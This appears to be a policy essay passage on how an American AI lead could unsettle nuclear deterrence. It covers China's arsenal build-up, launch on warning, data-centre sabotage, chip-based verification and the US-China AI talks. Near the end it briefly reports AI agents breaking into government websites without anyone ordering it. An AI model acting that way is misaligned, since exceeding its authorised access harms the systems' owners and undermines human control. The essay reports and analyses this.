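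Much of what China did in 2026 fits this strategy. Its best models stayed some months behind the American ones, and its developers probably made part of their progress by copying. China is also trying to do without American hardware. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it wants to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in showing that American controls work.

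Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and tight controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to build it first. The researchers quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies, which can use the story to argue against regulation. The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China.

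This evidence comes from public behaviour, and a government racing in secret would not announce it. But China lets its companies publish the weights of their best models, which would be odd if it were seeking a monopoly. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the Americans are racing. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again and restricted Chinese customers' use of rented computing power abroad. Such measures may lengthen the American lead, but they also make it harder for China to follow closely behind, which makes its other options relatively more attractive.

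### More weapons, or better hidden ones

A follower that can't match the leader's AI can still protect its ability to retaliate. If the leader has a 95% chance of destroying any given missile launcher, a follower with 100 launchers can expect five to survive. If better AI raises that chance to 99%, the follower would need 400 more launchers to expect five survivors. It could get the same result with its original 100 by improving its decoys and hiding places enough to bring the leader's chance back down to 95%.

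The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also dug some 300 new missile silos. This build-up began before today's frontier models existed, so fear of American AI can't have started it. Analysts usually attribute it at least partly to American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, which could together threaten a small arsenal. If they are right, China has already expanded its arsenal in response to one technological threat to its deterrent, and it might respond to AI in the same way.

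Building a larger or better-hidden arsenal is the least dangerous of the strong responses, because it doesn't require the follower to attack anyone or decide faster in a crisis. But the leader may not see it as defensive. More Chinese missiles could also destroy more American ones, and if the American government saw them as a threat, it might respond with more interceptors and warheads.

### Launching sooner

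Launch on warning is cheaper than building submarines, because a state only has to change its orders and trust its sensors. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows its president to use nuclear weapons when Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory. China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon says China is building satellites and radars that would let it fire back before incoming warheads land.

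A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 or 15 minutes. A government with so little time might want AI to analyse the warning data. Horowitz illustrates the risk with a night in 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. An AI system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. A future officer in Petrov's position might also trust the system too much to question it, or the job might no longer exist.

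Horowitz argues that the danger depends mainly on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack. If a government is sure its submarines would survive, it can wait out a doubtful alarm and has little reason to take risks with AI. It has a much stronger reason to automate its warning systems, and perhaps its response, if it expects to lose its missiles within minutes.

The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it developed its Perimeter system, but it still feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order a launch. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Horowitz notes that people still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. An AI lead that threatened a rival's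 command network could revive the fear behind Perimeter.

One Soviet system is weak evidence for a general rule, and Horowitz acknowledges that states have barely begun to add AI to their nuclear forces. He also expects that people will tend to overestimate a new technology at first and may underestimate it later. A state that fears a rival's lead would probably adopt AI in the early period, when errors are most common and its officers are least inclined to look for them.

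### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents sabotage as a way to keep the peace. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer of Meta. They argue that a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence threatens all its rivals, because it may dominate them if it succeeds and endanger everyone if it loses control of the technology. They conclude that rivals will sabotage the project, first by hacking it and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Since every government knows this, they argue, none should make the attempt.

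"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. The paper argues that this situation largely exists already and that governments should make it more stable. It recommends that states make clear which provocations would lead to which attacks, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill few people.

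One advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to trust the leader. It also deals with the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI, which even an honest promise of good behaviour would not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that without a restraint of this kind, officials would accept a large risk of losing control to avoid losing a race. Rendall and colleagues quote them comparing this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

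Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI project, since a company that keeps copies of its model in several places might lose only a few weeks. Bombing would do more damage, but the two leading AI states have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* on this point. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

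The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because training a dangerous model may look from outside like training any other, whereas nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for routine activity. A follower could attack a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. If the leader's AI improves as quickly as some people expect, the follower might not recognise the danger until it was too late to act.

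A threat to retaliate in kind would also do little to protect the leader. Mueller, citing an analysis he wrote with two RAND colleagues, compares this to chess, where a losing player will happily trade a rook for a queen. If each side destroys the other's data centres, the follower loses the less advanced programme. This makes the follower's threat of sabotage more believable, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would want, but also makes sabotage more likely.

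### When fear leads to an attack

Stability depends on leaders' beliefs about AI, as Mueller argues. How strongly a follower must believe in the danger before it attacks depends on the kind of attack.

Suppose a follower considers domination by the leader half as bad as nuclear war. An attack is then worthwhile to the follower if half the chance of domination, multiplied by the chance that the attack prevents it, exceeds the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. The figures in the table are invented.

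| Attack on the leader's AI | Chance it works | Chance it leads to nuclear war | Follower attacks if it puts the chance of domination above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack the follower can deny | 30% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Sabotage by agents | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Missile strike | 90% | 40% | 89% |

A follower would have to be almost certain of the danger before firing missiles at data centres, but a mild suspicion could be enough to prompt a cyberattack. The most likely attacks are therefore small and hard to trace, which is consistent with Mueller's view that such attacks are the hardest to deter. The conflict may still escalate if the leader discovers who was responsible.

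The leader can change each of these figures. It can make attacks less likely to succeed by guarding its data centres and storing copies of its models elsewhere. If this cut the cyberattack's chance of success from 30% to 10%, the follower would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above 10%. The leader can also threaten retaliation, but this works only if it can identify the attacker and the attacker believes the threat. Finally, it can try to reduce the follower's fear of domination.

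Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who think a preventive attack most likely, and RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette among those who think it least likely. Mueller is fairly optimistic. He notes that leaders usually avoid risks they know are large, and that wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years. But he also cites Japan, which attacked a much stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would only get worse.

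### What Beijing and Moscow say

China's government has said since 2017 that it wants China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but in public it talks more about sharing AI than about winning. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He urged countries to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. A country that is behind has reason to prefer sharing, so these speeches are weak evidence of what China would do if it took the lead.

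Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's military, the PLA, wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). American commanders want the same from Maven. This aim doesn't show that Chinese generals expect AI to decide a war, or that they fear an American disarming strike.

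President Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Russia doesn't build frontier models, so it can't follow the leader as closely as China does. If it came to fear American AI, it would probably have to rely more on its nuclear forces, and it has already developed unusual weapons to get past American defences. Horowitz lists the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia, as nuclear powers that have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. By his argument, this makes it especially important that Russia stay confident it could retaliate.

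### What a follower can check for itself

A follower can judge the strength of its own forces better than it can judge the leader's intentions. If it has submarines it trusts and a command network that no hacker can reach, it may not need to know what is happening inside the leader's data centres. Confidence in its own forces is the most reliable form of reassurance, and the follower can build most of it without the leader's help. But the leader might find a way to track the submarines without the follower noticing.

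The leader can help reassure a rival by limiting the equipment it would need for a disarming strike. A rival can count interceptor sites, submarine-hunting aircraft and most satellites. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend no more than two sites each against long-range missiles, a limit later reduced to one, and each used its own satellites to check on the other. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Such a limit can end, but the other side gets a warning, and building a large defence takes years.

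A modern version could leave the leader free to develop the best AI in the world. It would not cover everything, since the leader might still attack a command network or find hidden launchers in pictures it already has. The leader would also give up some of its ability to limit the damage in a nuclear war. But the United States has made this kind of choice before. According to Patell and Guest, it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

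Mueller advises that a state that leads in AI should not oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces if its rival is already nervous. He concedes that the American government has little control over such claims, since companies raise money by promising enormous change. But the government does control its own language, and its decision to call all AI "super intelligence" is the opposite of what he recommends.

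### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The simplest way is for the president to promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, since breaking that promise would damage the country's reputation. The government could also write this principle into the rules for how its AI models behave.

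They identify two reasons why a rival might not believe this promise. The first is an extreme form of the commitment problem. A damaged reputation seriously harms a state that needs its allies and trading partners, but it might seem trivial to one that could dominate the world. The second is that the government would change. American voters will choose a new president in 2028, and even the officials who made the promise might think differently once they had so much power.

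A rival might not distinguish between the government and the companies developing AI. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise by the Pentagon would not reassure a rival who thought that a company could develop the decisive weapon and hand it to the military later.

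But the promise of restraint can work without fully convincing the rival. To fear domination, the rival must believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it will use it. If the rival puts these probabilities at 80%, 60% and 70%, it sees a 34% chance of domination (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7). If the promise lowers only the third, to 40%, the chance falls to 19%. In the table above, that is just low enough to prevent sabotage by agents, but not a cyberattack.

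A promise alone probably wouldn't reduce the third figure by that much, because promises are easy to make and the follower can't check whether the leader's models follow the rules. Patell and Guest have a higher opinion of measures that would make domination difficult even for a government that wanted it, but they consider the most effective ones speculative, partly because those depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

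### Inspecting the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed using these chips to verify how models are trained. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would sample chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record matched the fingerprints. Chipmakers would report where they sent their chips so that inspectors knew where to look.

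Inspecting even a small sample of chips could be very effective. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden project, inspectors who examine 100 chips at random have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of the 5,000 (1 − 0.95^100). However, they would find nothing if the project used chips in a building they didn't know about. Rendall and colleagues add that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and inspectors couldn't track all of it.

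Both sides would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or switch them off. Nvidia denied it, but China is unlikely to trust American chips to monitor American data centres. Engineers from both countries would have to examine the design, and doing so might reveal weaknesses that either side could exploit.

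Inspections of this kind would show how much training a state was doing but reveal much less about how it used the resulting models. A model used to find missile launchers in satellite images may be almost the same as one used to find damaged crops. A follower worried about information superiority would most want to know which data the leader gives the model and what the leader has learned from it, and no intelligence agency would let a rival see that.

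The main difficulty with all verification of AI is that whatever reassures a rival may also expose what the leader wants to protect. An inspector who can confirm what a model does may also learn how to copy or deceive it, or where to attack it. If the leader keeps inspectors out, its rival has to guess what the model does. Mueller describes the same conflict in deterrence, where a state can't maximize both its own protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

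### A cartel in place of a treaty

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two more contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why this difficulty is worse for AI than for nuclear technology. A state that lets inspectors into a nuclear power plant reveals little about its tanks and aircraft, because the plant is separate from them. AI is spreading through the whole economy and military, and its civilian and military uses often look the same, so an inspector would have to see many other uses to check one. Vaynman and Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, and they reject the popular proposal for an AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants.

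One proposal is for governments to make military AI look different from civilian AI. Rockets are a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground and kept their liquid fuel. The governments did this for practical reasons, but it also made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart.

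Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel for AI, in which the leading states and companies would agree on common standards for AI in weapons. The standards might require separate hardware, isolated networks, special safety procedures or a technical watermark that civilian models don't have. Companies would join because governments pay well, outsiders could lose access to valuable markets, and states would help pay for compliance.

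This might work for drones and missiles, which inspectors could examine. It would do less to reassure a follower about intelligence and planning, where armed forces are increasingly using commercial models. The Pentagon's staff already use them through GenAI.mil and in Maven. Isolated military systems would also be easier for an enemy to identify and attack. A watermark proves only that a marked system is military, so a state could cheat by leaving it off.

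Vaynman and Volpe assume that neither the United States nor China will get far ahead and that breakthroughs will be hard to hide because companies want to advertise them. Under those conditions, a leader has less to lose by cooperating. If the lead grew quickly and companies kept their best models to themselves, the leader would have less reason to cooperate just when its rival most needed reassurance.

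### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check what software the other uses in its command posts, and a human could give the order after reading only what an AI model had written. But the agreement still has some value, because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has reason to keep its promise even when the other cannot check. By Horowitz's argument, this reason would weaken if either government stopped trusting its ability to retaliate.

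The Trump administration has since added broader talks on AI. Officials held the first round in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

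On 10 November Bessent said the channel, which was still being set up, would let the United States and China promptly warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). They scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

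Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would extend the 2024 agreement well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that this was not in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Without a shared text, the two armies could disagree about what counts as a major action, or about whether a person who approves 1,000 targets in a day is really involved in each decision. Trump also said at the summit that the United States would not allow any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

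The incident channel could help the United States explain an accidental intrusion by its AI agents, but it would not show China how good American AI is. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into government websites in the United States and Australia, though no one had ordered it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. If such agents broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might think an attack had begun. An American official could call to say it was an accident, but he would say the same if it were deliberate. To be convincing, he would have to say which machines the agents had entered and how. Chinese engineers could then check his account, but they would also learn how American agents break into networks.

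The governments may not even have this information to share. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies supervise them, and none specialises in AI safety.

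Horowitz suggests another modest step, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. The two sides would tell each other where they were deploying such systems, so that a stray drone would be less likely to start a fight. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if every attempt to limit AI fails. The leader would give away little of its military advantage by sharing methods for keeping AI under control, and it would have its own reasons to want its rival to use them.
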